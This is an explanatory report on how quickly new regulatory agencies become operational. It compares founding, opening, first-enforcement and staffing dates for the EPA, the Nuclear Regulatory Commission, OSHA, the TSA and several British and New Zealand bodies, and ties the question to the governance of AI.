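# How long new regulatory agencies take to become operational, from the EPA to the EU AI Office

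## What does it mean for a new regulator to be operational?

A regulator is a public body that sets standards for firms or individuals, monitors performance against those standards and enforces compliance. This matches the definition in *What is regulation?*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. A standard may be a licence condition, a price cap or a voluntary code of practice. Monitoring can mean reviewing paperwork that firms submit or sending inspectors to their sites. Enforcement ranges from publishing offenders' names to fining them or barring them from the industry.

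Ministers sometimes do all this themselves, but parliaments often give the work to a body at arm's length from ministers. This makes it easier to keep technical experts and to decide cases consistently when governments change. The Institute for Government counted 116 bodies with regulatory functions in the United Kingdom in March 2024.

A government can create a regulator with a signature. The United States created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, the Transportation Security Administration after the attacks of September 2001, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis. The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. But on the day of the signature, the regulator may have no chief executive, inspectors, office or rules to enforce. It starts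 investigating companies and forcing them to comply after a delay that varies greatly.

The delay matters for AI because the systems now advance within months. Some people conclude that if a regulator takes years to build, work on governing AI will come too late for the systems that matter most.

### Staff, powers and standing

A regulator is operational when it has the staff, legal powers and standing to investigate a firm and make it change what it does. Regulators do not acquire all three at once, and there are recent British examples of regulators lacking each one.

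The UK's main chemicals regulator had its legal duties years before it expected to have enough staff to carry them out fully. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a long-established workplace safety regulator, took on the role when the UK left the European Union's regulatory system on 31 December 2020. From that day it had greater responsibility for evaluating chemical risks and for authorising pesticides and biocides (such as disinfectants and wood preservatives). According to *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, HSE enlarged its chemicals division by 46% between September 2020 and March 2022 but had trouble finding experienced toxicologists. It reported spending a quarter of the division's staff time on training in 2021-22. In May 2022 it expected to need four more years to reach its planned capacity, which would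 be more than five years after the duties began. HSE was also still building its programme for assessing biocidal substances, so it extended approvals that were due to expire in 2021-22 to at least 2023.

The Food Standards Agency had the reverse problem. Its Food Crime Unit received resources in 2018 to tackle food fraud but, according to the National Audit Office's *Principles of effective regulation* (2021), it lacked the full range of investigative powers and had to work with police forces instead. Only new legislation could give it the missing compulsory powers, which are legal powers to demand information, access or a change in conduct, with a penalty for refusing. Such powers can also go out of date. Until 2014 the Gambling Commission had only limited powers over gambling websites based outside Great Britain, and Parliament had to pass a law to bring all commercial gambling in the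 country within its reach.

Standing, or credibility, is the expectation among firms that the regulator knows its subject, will follow through, and will have the backing of courts and ministers when it does. A firm that doubts this can stall or go over the regulator's head. Political scientists who study agencies' reputations treat standing as something an agency earns over years, but a new body can lose its backing quickly. The Institute for Government's *Why new public bodies fail*, which draws on interviews with 35 people who helped to create six British bodies, describes two cases. The Trade Remedies Authority, which advises on measures against unfairly cheap or subsidised imports, began with some ability to bind the government. Two years after its launch, the government cut that ability back because new ministers saw less value in a technocratic body that shielded them from producers'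 lobbying. The Independent Commission on Civil Aviation Noise lasted less than three years because politicians, civil servants and its own leaders never agreed on what it was for. In the trade case, the loss of political support also weakened the body's legal power, so the parts of operational capacity are not independent of one another.

### Four dates

Four dates are useful for comparing agencies. The founding date is the day the law or decision that created the body was signed or adopted. The opening date is the day the body began work under its own name. The third is the date of its first compulsory act, meaning its first formal use of a legal power against a named party, such as a notice, a binding demand for documents or a penalty. The fourth is the date it reached its planned staffing.

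None of these measures is perfect. Counting from the founding date leaves out the time it takes to pass a law, which can be long. In Britain, the committee that manages the government's bills usually receives about twice as many bids as there are slots in a parliamentary session, according to *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* (2024), the Cabinet Office's guidance for departments creating public bodies. A first compulsory act may come late because no firm has given cause for one, or because the regulator would rather persuade than punish.

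Planned staffing is the least reliable of the four, because the plan rests on a guess about the workload. The Food Standards Agency expected about 150 applications for authorisation of food and feed products after the UK left the EU. The National Audit Office found that it was handling 428 at the end of 2021, partly because cannabidiol products already on sale now needed authorisation. Established agencies can have shortages too. The Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and cartels, had a quarter of its legal posts vacant in March 2022.

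New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation shows how widely the answers can differ. It is a small central department that works on the quality of the rules other public bodies write and apply. It does not license or fine companies, so its nearest equivalent to a first compulsory act is its first review of a whole sector. It is still a useful example because its records are unusually complete and a regulator of firms would have much the same trouble filling its posts.

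The cabinet agreed on 23 January 2024 to create the Ministry for Regulation, which legally came into existence 38 days later, on 1 March. The Public Service Commission's *Establishment of the Ministry for Regulation* (2024), a briefing that officials sent to the responsible minister on 12 February, shows how little they expected to be in place on its first day. The first team would be half a dozen people on loan from other departments, who would spend most of their time designing the organisation, recruiting staff and setting up its systems. The ministry would have its own bank account, though another agency might run its payroll. The Treasury would keep running the existing checks on proposed regulations until that work moved to the ministry. The ministry would need months to hire its staff and start working in all areas, and officials thought October 2024 "a realistic goal" for a full team.

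A temporary chief executive and nine people on loan began the work, according to the Ministry for Regulation's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Twelve more people arrived on 1 May from the Treasury and the business ministry. On 5 June the minister announced the first sector review, of early childhood education. By 16 August the ministry had 63 staff, with more on fixed-term contracts than in permanent jobs, and planned to have 91 permanent positions, according to its *building up from establishment phase with a big job to do* (2024). On 23 October, in the month officials had named, it was still advertising jobs, according to its *Our progress continues* (2024). By 30 June 2025 it had 75 permanent staff. The annual report also mentions a team of 89, which presumably includes people on other terms.

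The ministry legally existed a little over five weeks after the cabinet's decision. It took about four and a half months to start its first review, and after more than 17 months it was still 16 permanent posts short. People who think governments can move fast and people who doubt it can therefore both cite accurate dates.

### Three ways of starting

Much depends on what a new regulator starts with. Governments can give it existing laws and transfer staff from existing agencies. These employees bring their work with them, including open cases, as well as technical knowledge and familiarity with the industry. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was formed by merging five bodies. The National Audit Office attributed the merger's success to decisive leadership and rigorous management, which kept ordinary business going while the organisations physically combined.

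Transfers still cost money and disrupt work. The Institute for Government estimates that creating a new British government department can cost around £15 million, excluding staff costs, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while people adjust. In New Zealand, the Public Service Commission worried that a badly run transfer of only a dozen people would drive away experienced staff and leave the teams being moved without access to their computer systems.

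A new regulator can inherit rules without the expertise behind them, as happened with chemicals in Britain. The government copied EU regulations into UK law in one day, so HSE had a rulebook from the start. But the EU's staff did not transfer, and British regulators lost access to European databases they had used to spot risks and enforce the law. Replacing that expertise has taken years.

A body that hires from scratch has no such stock to draw on. The Trade Remedies Authority had to build functions that the UK had not performed for decades, and the Institute for Government argues that it needed leaders at first with the technical expertise to do this credibly while much was uncertain. A new body also cannot employ anyone until it exists, yet it needs a working executive team before it can take on its statutory functions. The Cabinet Office therefore advises departments to put the first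 chief executive on their own payroll before the new body exists.

Much of the Cabinet Office's other advice covers practical matters that no founding statute mentions, such as waiting for security clearances, buying specialist software and having working email addresses on the first day. Uncertain funding slows hiring further, whichever way a body starts. The UK Health Security Agency faced large cuts in its first year, which delayed recruitment, even to its board.

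Governments can also set up an expert body before it has powers. One example is Great British Railways, a planned public body that will run the railways and is not mainly a regulator. The head of Network Rail and senior transport officials convened it "in shadow form", as the Institute for Government describes it, before the law on public ownership of passenger services had passed. The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, mostly fit this pattern too, since they usually have no compulsory powers. Such a body can start hiring and learning before parliament grants it powers, but firms cooperate only as far as they choose to, and the powers may never come.

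In practice, agencies tend to mix these staffing methods. Within six months of opening, New Zealand's ministry had people on loan, transferred staff and new recruits.

### Why an early first act proves little

In Britain, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury require a new public body to have its first review 18 to 24 months after it begins operating. Judging a regulator sooner, by an early enforcement case, can be misleading.

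The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started quickly. President Nixon signed its founding law on 29 December 1970 and, by OSHA's own chronology, the agency opened on 28 April 1971. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, OSHA issued its first citation on 28 May to the Allied Chemical Corporation, which had let mercury pool on floors and working surfaces at a chlorine plant in Moundsville, West Virginia. OSHA's first compulsory act therefore came five months after the law was signed and one month after the agency opened.

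OSHA could issue the citation so quickly because it relied on the general duty clause, the part of the Act that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The agency did not need a rule of its own, and it did not yet have one. OSHA dates its first standards to 29 May, the day after the citation. Many of these were existing voluntary standards, which the Act let the agency turn into regulations.

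OSHA was slower to write new rules. The Center for Public Integrity reported that, 44 years after the Moundsville citation, the agency had issued only 36 health standards and relied on mostly outdated exposure limits for the 470 substances it regulated. The agency doesn't deserve all the blame, since courts, Congress and the White House can each hold up a rule. Some of its standards also seem to have mattered a great deal. OSHA says that cases of byssinosis, the "brown lung" disease of textile workers, have fallen to 0.1 per 10,000 workers since it issued its cotton dust standard in June 1978.

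That standard came seven years after the agency opened. Setting a safe limit for a chemical requires toxicologists, economists, and lawyers who can defend the number in court, which is more than the inspector and clause in a statute needed to cite a company for mercury on a factory floor. The Moundsville citation therefore couldn't show how well OSHA would set such limits.

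## How could the EPA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission start work so quickly?

Two American agencies started work quickly because each opened with a large staff transferred from elsewhere in government and with laws already in force. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, threatened three big cities with legal action within about ten days of opening. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, demanded checks at 23 reactors when it was 11 days old. But the NRC came almost whole from a single agency, while the EPA's staff came from several departments, and some of them had spent years working against each other.

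### Assembling the EPA

President Nixon created the EPA without a new statute, by sending Congress a reorganization plan. A law that has since lapsed allowed presidents to move agencies, or parts of them, into one organisation this way. The plan took effect unless Congress vetoed it within 60 days, as William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, explained in the EPA Alumni Association's *Interview with Bill Ruckelshaus and his former assistants* (2013). Nixon sent his plan on 9 July 1970. The EPA officially opened on 2 December, and Ruckelshaus took the oath two days later.

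A small team planned the EPA before it opened. Douglas Costle, who later ran the agency, had worked for the council that recommended creating it. In late summer and autumn, he and a few officials at the White House budget office decided which programmes would move to the EPA, leaving out workplace safety. They also considered whether the agency should have laboratories and drew up options for its organisation chart. Gary Baise, Ruckelshaus's first chief of staff, told the EPA Alumni Association that this work gave the agency "a much faster start" than it would otherwise have had.

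The staff came with their programmes. According to Wisman (1985), in *EPA History (1970-1985)*, Nixon's plan moved 15 units:

- The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare gave up its work on air pollution, solid waste, radiological health, drinking water and pesticide residues.
- The Interior Department supplied water quality and the review of pesticide labels.
- The Agriculture Department supplied pesticide registration.
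- The Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Radiation Council supplied radiation standards.

*The Guardian* (Williams, 1993), an official history of the EPA's first three years, puts the agency's initial workforce at more than 5,000. Ruckelshaus and his assistants remembered about 6,000.

Ruckelshaus had never managed anything near that size, but he had experience with enforcement. As a deputy attorney general in Indiana in the 1960s, he drove around the state with a federal health official, sampling and photographing filthy rivers, and then called the polluters before a state board. This worked largely because the violations were so flagrant. He arrived in Washington believing that the pollution laws needed only a central enforcement effort.

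### Notices to three cities

Seven days after taking office, Ruckelshaus told a national meeting of city leaders in Atlanta that the EPA was serving formal notices on Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland, giving each city 180 days to stop violating water quality standards. All three had fallen far behind on earlier promises to federal and state officials. Ruckelshaus recalled in 2013 that many city governments were waiting for federal grants before building sewage treatment plants, although nothing in the law excused them in the meantime.

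The EPA gave the three cities notices that day, although accounts disagree, including Ruckelshaus's own. In *Environmental Regulation*, a short memoir for the agency's magazine, Ruckelshaus (1988) wrote that "we filed suit" against the cities, but in the 2013 interview he called it an order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the time, in a passage Wisman quotes, that the cities had to halt the alleged violations within 180 days "or face a possible Federal suit". Williams also describes notices and adds that Ruckelshaus wanted to keep the courts as a last resort. The newspaper report is the best evidence because it dates from the event, and its reference to a possible suit implies that the government had not yet sued.

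The EPA's speed looks less impressive because sending a notice was easier than filing a lawsuit. To send a notice, the agency needed to know that a city was breaking a standard, and its inherited staff had known that for years. A lawsuit would also have required government lawyers and evidence that could hold up in court. The notices still count as a first compulsory act because they were formal, named the offender and carried the threat of a court case.

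Cleveland's mayor, Carl Stokes, responded to the notices by accusing Ruckelshaus of attacking cities run by Democrats. Ruckelshaus conceded decades later that he had been "a little more aggressive than I needed to be", but he thought the notices had shown that the government was serious.

### Old laws and new ones

The EPA started with weak powers. Charles Elkins, who had worked on Costle's team, recalled that the agency could not limit what particular industries discharged into water and had authority only over waters that crossed state lines. States set the air standards, using criteria that federal agencies published. Baise remembered Ruckelshaus struggling over what to do about the big industrial cases "because we really have no authority".

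The EPA found some of its early powers in the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which prohibited dumping refuse into navigable waters without a permit. The agency used the act to run a permit programme for industrial discharges, and Ruckelshaus wrote that it ended up classifying even hot water from power plants as refuse. The act gave the EPA broad federal powers to threaten companies with while Congress was still debating a better law. In its first year the agency referred 152 pollution cases to the Justice Department, most of them about water. A referral is only a request to prosecute, so the figure shows how much casework the staff could produce, not how many polluters they stopped. Ruckelshaus had not planned to use the courts so heavily, but according to Williams, he soon ran out of milder options because the problem was so large.

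The EPA gained better powers one statute at a time. About a month after it opened, Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act that gave it 120 days to set national air standards. The agency had little science to work from and almost no analysis of what the standards would cost. When Ruckelshaus returned to run the EPA in the 1980s, he was dismayed to find that much of the health evidence behind a revised standard for airborne particles came from the same studies his staff had used the first time.

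In 1972 Congress rewrote the water law around limits on each discharge. It also let the EPA control how people used pesticides, while the old pesticide law had covered little more than the label. Laws on drinking water (1974), toxic chemicals (1976) and hazardous waste (1976) followed. The EPA was issuing notices in its second week, but it waited up to six years for some of its main powers.

Even where the EPA inherited a usable power, finishing a case could take far longer than opening it, as happened with the pesticide DDT. The EPA took over pesticide registration from the Agriculture Department in December 1970, along with a court order to reconsider DDT. One month later, Ruckelshaus announced that he intended to cancel all the remaining DDT registrations, which covered some 320 products. Seven months of hearings followed, with 125 witnesses and 8,900 pages of testimony, and led to an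 administrative ruling that DDT should stay on the market. The EPA's lawyers argued against this ruling before Ruckelshaus, who was the final judge. In June 1972, a year and a half after the EPA took over registration, he cancelled the remaining uses on crops.

### Armco Steel

The case against Armco Steel tested whether the EPA could make a large company obey. Companies in the 1960s had often negotiated clean-up timetables with state agencies and then ignored them, knowing that the states had neither the power nor the wish to enforce them. In mid-September 1971, a federal judge found that Armco's plant on the Houston Ship Channel was releasing more than half a ton of toxic chemicals a day, mostly cyanides and phenols, plus three to six tons of ammonia. The judge ordered Armco to stop all releases into the channel, which threatened to close the company's Houston furnaces.

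Williams dates the EPA's referral of the case to nine months before the ruling, or about mid-December 1970, when the agency was two weeks old. That was too little time to build such a case, so most of the evidence presumably came from the programmes the EPA had absorbed.

Armco's president, William Verity, wrote to Nixon to complain that the EPA had broken Nixon's promise not to make industry a "whipping boy" for environmental problems. A White House aide called in John Quarles, the EPA's head of enforcement, and strongly suggested a 60-day stay of the court's order while the two sides negotiated. Armco then warned the White House that 300 workers would lose their jobs at once. Quarles telephoned the EPA's regional staff while another presidential aide listened in, and they told him that Armco had planned those layoffs before the agency acted. The White House still kept pressing for a compromise.

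The *Washington Star* broke the deadlock by revealing that Armco had contributed significantly to Nixon's campaign. The embarrassed administration needed a settlement that looked proper, and Armco agreed to install proven waste treatment technology under EPA guidelines. This was less than the judge had ordered, but still a real change at the plant. Henry Reuss, a congressman who chaired a subcommittee on conservation, then called officials from the White House, the EPA and the Justice Department to explain themselves. He suggested that the EPA should enforce what Congress required, regardless of what the administration thought.

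Although the EPA had the staff and a legal power that a court had upheld, it nearly lost the case because of a letter from a company president. Its regional employees' knowledge of the plant helped, and so did luck, since the agency did not control what the *Star* printed.

### The price of merging rivals

The EPA's employees were used to four different sets of policies and procedures when they arrived, and Wisman writes that it took several years to bring "relative order out of the resulting chaos". Pesticides were the worst case, because the Agriculture Department's office had a legal duty to promote their use and the health department's office had a duty to regulate it. A third group, from the Interior Department, worked to protect fish and birds. Ruckelshaus put all three groups in one building.

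A larger problem was how to organise the staff. One option was to keep separate offices for air, water, waste, pesticides and radiation. Alain Enthoven, an analyst from the Defense Department, proposed organising by function instead, with one group setting standards for every kind of pollution, another doing research and a third enforcing. This would have made it easier to deal with pollution that moves between air, water and land, as when filtering poison out of smoke leaves poisonous sludge to bury. But the statutes dealt with air and water separately, and Ruckelshaus wanted quick results.

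On Costle's advice, Ruckelshaus chose to reorganise the EPA by function in three phases. In the first, he kept the five old programme offices and added three functional divisions. In the second, which began in late April 1971, he merged the five offices into two, one for air and water and one for everything else. The third phase, which would have abolished the programme offices, never happened. Neither Ruckelshaus nor his successors had the time or resources for it amid so many enforcement fights, and Williams thinks they may also have lacked the inclination.

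Williams concludes that stopping halfway condemned the agency to reopen the same argument periodically. Ruckelshaus said that offices working separately can shift pollution from air to water to land, "declaring victory at each step along the way", and in 2013 he believed the EPA still did this to some extent. In 1974 several outside reviews, and one by the EPA's own staff, criticised its research office for having too many layers of management and lacking long-range goals. The merger does not explain all of these problems, since the critics also blamed the many congressional committees that oversaw the research. The EPA could act in its first month because Ruckelshaus left the old offices alone, but once they were busy it was hard to justify taking them apart.

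### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The NRC was formed by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had created in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) argues that these duties proved incompatible and gradually damaged the AEC's credibility on safety. During the 1960s more and more critics called its rules on radiation and reactor design too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs.

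On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act (*Public Law 93-438*, 1974), which split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into two agencies. Both began operations 100 days later, on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, the official history of the break-up (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took the research and about 6,300 employees. The NRC took the licensing and inspection work and about 1,970 people from the AEC's regulatory staff.

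The AEC's regulators could be separated fairly cleanly because they already worked as a distinct group, which the AEC had reorganised into three directorates in 1972. The new act also transferred the regulatory parts of the 1954 law, so the NRC could begin inspections without first writing a new rulebook or relicensing the industry. During 1975 it administered about 11,000 licences for facilities, nuclear materials and individual reactor operators, according to its *Annual Report 1975*.

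The NRC's inspectors kept working while the new parts of the agency were set up. The five commissioners formally took their oaths on 23 January, four days after the agency opened. The act required a research office, and the commissioners set up separate offices for inspection and for standards. On 3 February the NRC asked Congress for extra funds for the current financial year, and by mid-April Congress had passed a bill authorising $50.2 million, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 994* (1975), a memo advising Ford on whether to sign.

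### The NRC's first months

The NRC's first test was a problem left over from the AEC. Since September 1974, cracks had been appearing in the pipes of boiling water reactors, a common design in which the reactor makes the steam that drives the turbine. On the day he took his oath, NRC chairman William Anders asked his staff for a briefing on the history and cause of the cracks. *Cracks in Four-Inch Bypass Lines* (Anders, 1975), his memo, mentions a new one at the Monticello plant.

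Five days later a power company telephoned the NRC's regional office to report five more cracks, at its Dresden 2 reactor in Illinois. These went through the pipe wall in the core spray system, which cools the fuel in an emergency. Workers noticed them only because they saw moisture seeping out after removing the insulation. On 30 January the NRC issued *Bulletin 75-01* (1975). It required the operator of every licensed boiling water reactor to inspect specified welds within 20 days, to telephone its schedule to the NRC within 72 hours, and to report the results within a day of finishing.

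The NRC's demand for inspections covered 23 reactors, and some had to shut down. Six days later two congressional committees held a joint hearing, which Congress published as *Nuclear Regulatory Commission action requiring safety inspections which resulted in shutdown* (1975). The inspections found no further cracks, but later that year cracking returned at the first plants and appeared at others. In late 1975 an NRC study group identified corrosion as the basic cause.

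The bulletin went to a whole class of reactors. The earliest clear example of an order against one company in the NRC's annual report dates from 22 February, when the agency told Green Bay X-Ray Service, a Wisconsin firm, to show why the NRC should not suspend its licensed work. The NRC wanted proof that employees were properly trained and that managers were in control. It withdrew the order on 9 May, after inspectors confirmed that the firm had improved. The agency had issued an order to West Virginia University on 19 February, but only to cancel one that the AEC had made in December.

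The report also lists nine fines between 1 January and 30 June 1975, totalling $46,750. The AEC may have imposed some of them, since the period starts 18 days before the NRC opened. The largest, $12,000, went to Boston Edison over quality checks at its Pilgrim plant. The smallest, $1,150, went to Gladstone Laboratories in Cincinnati for poor radiation safety, after inspections over three years had repeatedly found similar failings. The AEC must have carried out nearly all of those inspections.

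By April the agency was making demands about another fault, unusual wear in the metal boxes that hold reactor fuel. According to an NRC document, the agency issued an order on 26 April confirming limits on how hard a Nebraska utility could run its reactor. The same day, it used an existing regulation to require that utility and the operators of ten other reactors to review recent monitoring data and report anything abnormal within seven days.

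By then the NRC was also dealing with a major accident. On 22 March a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks around electrical cables when the flame ignited the foam sealing them. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables. Operators safely shut down both working reactors, but one lost its emergency cooling system for several hours, and they had to cool its fuel by other means.

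The NRC was nine weeks old at the time of the fire. Its inspectors investigated how the fire started and whether the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owned the plant, had broken its licence. Its reactor specialists assessed the plant's safety, while a special review group studied how to prevent such fires elsewhere. The agency ordered follow-up inspections at every operating power reactor in the country, sent the Authority a notice of violation, and changed the plant's licences to keep the reactors safely shut down during repairs. In September it allowed rebuilding with sprinklers, fire barriers and a non-flammable seal. The review group was still working at the end of the year.

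Most of this comes from the NRC's own report to the president, in which the agency was unlikely to describe itself as slow. But the bulletin is an independent check on one date. Inspections and investigations also rose from 3,070 in financial year 1974 to 4,003 in 1975, which ended in June and included the changeover. That increase is hard to explain if the break-up had severely disrupted the staff's work.

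### How long had the capacity taken to build?

The NRC's first 11 days drew on about 20 years of earlier work at the AEC. The AEC set up its regulatory staff soon after the 1954 act, and they quickly wrote rules on radiation protection, the handling of nuclear materials and the qualifications of reactor operators. They also designed a two-step licensing procedure, with a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. Nobody yet knew which type of reactor would succeed or how its metals would behave under radiation, so the staff judged each application separately, with advice from a panel of outside experts. The panel's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The NRC did not complete detailed written plans for its staff to follow when reviewing a reactor's safety until 1975.

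The AEC's early record also shows that a regulator can start making decisions long before it has that kind of depth. In January 1956, less than two years after the act, a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit despite its expert panel's reservations, which gave people reason to doubt the decision. Walker and Wellock treat the dispute that followed as a sign that the agency's wish to promote nuclear power could influence its judgement on safety.

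The programmes the EPA inherited began at different times. The federal pesticide law dated from 1947, the first general federal law on water pollution from 1948 and the first on air pollution from 1955. The programmes behind the EPA's first cases were therefore roughly 15 to 23 years old, although Congress had rewritten and enlarged several of them.

Both agencies started quickly because most of the slow work was already done. This almost fully explains the NRC's speed. If Congress had left the AEC alone, the same inspectors would probably have sent much the same bulletin about the same pipes. The NRC's speed shows how little the change of name interrupted them, and is almost no guide to how long it would take to build a nuclear regulator from scratch.

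Inherited staff and laws can't fully explain the EPA's quick start, because the same employees worked for the same government in November 1970, and the Rivers and Harbors Act had been law for 71 years. In December, the programmes came under one person, Ruckelshaus, who wanted to use them where everyone could see. The timing also suited him. Millions of Americans had marked the first Earth Day that April, and tens of thousands of people applied to work at the agency in its first few months. The pollution was easy to see and smell, and some of the companies responsible were openly defiant. Ruckelshaus called it "an almost ideal situation" for starting fast.

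OSHA issued its first citation about as long after its founding law as the three notices came after Nixon's plan, so an agency evidently doesn't need to inherit 5,000 people to take a single early action. But producing 152 cases for prosecution in a year, or inspecting every power reactor in the country after a fire, is much harder without a trained staff already in place.

Inheritance also had limits, because the NRC received the people and rules that the AEC's critics had been attacking. The split mainly improved the regulator's standing, since it no longer had to promote the industry. The NRC (2014) has described that separation as the basis of "credible oversight". The agency was still vulnerable to politics, and Wellock and Boyle describe how it survived an effort to dismantle it in the early 1980s, after the accident at Three Mile Island. In a Department of Energy (2025) notice about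 their book, Boyle described the successor agencies' early years as "a series of related crises".

### The dates compared

| | EPA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 9 July 1970 (Nixon sends the plan to Congress) | 11 October 1974 |
| Opening date | 2 December 1970 | 19 January 1975 |
| First compulsory act | About 11 December 1970 (notices to three cities) | 30 January 1975 (inspection bulletin), or 22 February for an order against a single firm |
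| Planned staffing | No clear date; more than 5,000 staff at opening | Almost reached by 31 December 1975, with 2,199 staff against 2,289 authorised |

The EPA has no clear date for when it was fully staffed because each new statute gave it more work. The NRC opened with about 86% of the staff that its next budget authorised. For both agencies, nearly all the delay came before they opened. The EPA took 146 days to open and another nine to take its first compulsory action, while the NRC took 100 days to open and another 11 to do the same.

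## How did the TSA hire about 60,000 people in a year, and what did the speed cost?

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had to hire nearly all of its staff, whereas the EPA and the NRC opened with most of theirs already in place. The TSA grew from 13 employees in January 2002 to about 65,000 a year later, according to *Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2003), Senate testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

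Most of the people the TSA hired X-rayed bags and searched passengers at airports. They did not investigate companies or write rules. The TSA also regulates airports and airlines, but it had only a few hundred airport inspectors. Its first year is therefore better evidence of how fast a government can hire than of how fast it can regulate.

### The task

Before the attacks of September 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers, and most used private security firms. Screeners' wages were low, and turnover at most large airports exceeded 100% a year. Congress gave the work to the federal government in the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, which President Bush signed on 19 November 2001. The TSA had one year to put federal screeners in all 429 commercial airports that needed them, and until 31 December 2002 to install enough machines to check every suitcase for explosives.

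Congress also let the head of the TSA hire and dismiss screeners and set their pay regardless of any other law, which freed the agency from the usual federal hiring rules. The qualifications were modest. Screeners had to be US citizens with good English, adequate sight and hearing, and a high-school diploma or suitable experience. They also had to pass tests and complete 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of on-the-job training, about two and a half weeks of full-time work in total.

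### Preparing to hire

The fullest account of the hiring is Government Executive's *Security Sweep*, a 2003 magazine article. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta and his colleagues decided that the TSA would meet the deadline whatever happened, and 16-hour days, seven days a week, became normal. They thought the department could not organise hiring on this scale, so they gave the job to contractors, even though the agency was meant to replace contractors. Mineta also recruited several executives from private companies, including a vice president of FedEx, to help temporarily.

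The TSA first had to decide what made a good screener. In early February 2002 it hired the National Skills Standards Board, a body connected to the Labor Department, to write job descriptions and design tests. Candidates would have to recognise objects on X-ray monitors, identify others by touch inside a box, and lift heavy boxes repeatedly. The board's team finished in one month work that normally takes six in the public sector, according to an industrial psychologist who worked on the project.

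On 4 March the TSA hired NCS Pearson, a Minnesota firm with little experience of federal recruitment, to find 30,000 screeners in 32 weeks for an estimated $103 million. Later that month the first 300 members of a mobile training team arrived in Oklahoma City to be trained themselves. The team grew to 3,000 people, who travelled between airports to train new screeners on the job.

Between March and June, TSA officials studied the law's requirements and their experience at the first airport, Baltimore/Washington, and doubled the hiring target to 60,000 to cover checked baggage too. They added 2,400 managers and administrative staff, replaced a planned 25-person call centre with one of 2,200, and told NCS Pearson to test candidates in hotels near each airport instead of at its own assessment centres. These changes delayed full-scale hiring and left the company 13 weeks for a job it had expected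 to do in 32.

### From 600 screeners to 44,000

By mid-April the TSA had hired only about 600 screeners, all of them for the mobile team. By 13 July, nearly two-thirds of the way through the year, it had 2,475, or 7% of the 33,000 it thought it needed to screen passengers alone (Dillingham 2002, *Aviation Security*). The Transportation Department's inspector general estimated that the agency would have to hire 7,600 a month to meet the deadline.

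Hiring went about twice as fast. The government's payroll centre entered the details of about 30,000 new screeners in August and September alone. On 18 November, officials announced that the TSA had hired more than 44,000 people and would have federal screeners working at all 429 airports the next morning, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners*.

By July the TSA had the tests, the contractors and the first trainers, and it could repeat the same routine at one airport after another, although its headcount was still so low that it looked likely to fail. NCS Pearson typically made job offers on a Friday, and Lockheed Martin, the training contractor, started classes the following Tuesday. After a week in the classroom, recruits spent 65 hours at the checkpoints with the mobile trainers. Only 2% of those with job offers failed the training.

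The TSA could be choosy because so many people applied. Government Executive gives these figures for the whole effort, including baggage screeners:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 1.7 million |
| Passed the first review and received an appointment for full testing | 418,908 |
| Completed the tests | 328,051 |
| Qualified | 129,120 |
| Accepted a job | 61,292 |
| Went into a reserve for later vacancies | 66,219 |

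Only one applicant in 13 qualified, but the TSA finished with more people in reserve than it had hired. It also nearly met the baggage deadline. By 31 December it was using explosives detection equipment on about 90% of checked bags and other methods, such as dogs and hand searches, on the rest. By then, Congress had allowed extensions of up to a year for airports that could not get their machines in time.

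### The bill

The NCS Pearson contract cost $700 million, about seven times the estimate. Around $600 million went to hiring and the rest to later personnel work. The price per screener rose from about $3,400 to nearly $10,000, so doubling the number of recruits explains only part of the increase. Gale Rossides, a senior TSA official, blamed the short schedule, which had forced the company to rent hotel space in peak season. The large number of people to test also raised the cost.

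The department's inspector general, Kenneth Mead, reported in February 2003 that the contract with NCS Pearson had no safeguards against rising costs and that the TSA had supervised the spending only loosely. TSA officials thought that $9 million of the $18 million paid to one subcontractor resulted from "wasteful and abusive spending practices", which they blamed on NCS Pearson's management. The company also struggled to connect its computers to the payroll system, and about 2% of screeners received late or incorrect pay.

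The more serious shortcut was in background checks. AP's *Official cites lax security in hiring of screeners* reported the Homeland Security Department inspector general's finding that in May 2003, more than 18,000 screeners who had worked for at least five months still lacked fingerprint or other legally required checks. Eighty-five turned out to be convicted felons, and the TSA later fired them. John Mica, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, gave a higher figure that May of about 22,000 out of 55,000 screeners without criminal checks. He added that fewer than 1% of those checked had a criminal background, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Thousands of U.S. airport screeners hired without background checks*. The number of bad hires was therefore probably small, but the TSA had left at least a third of its screeners without required checks.

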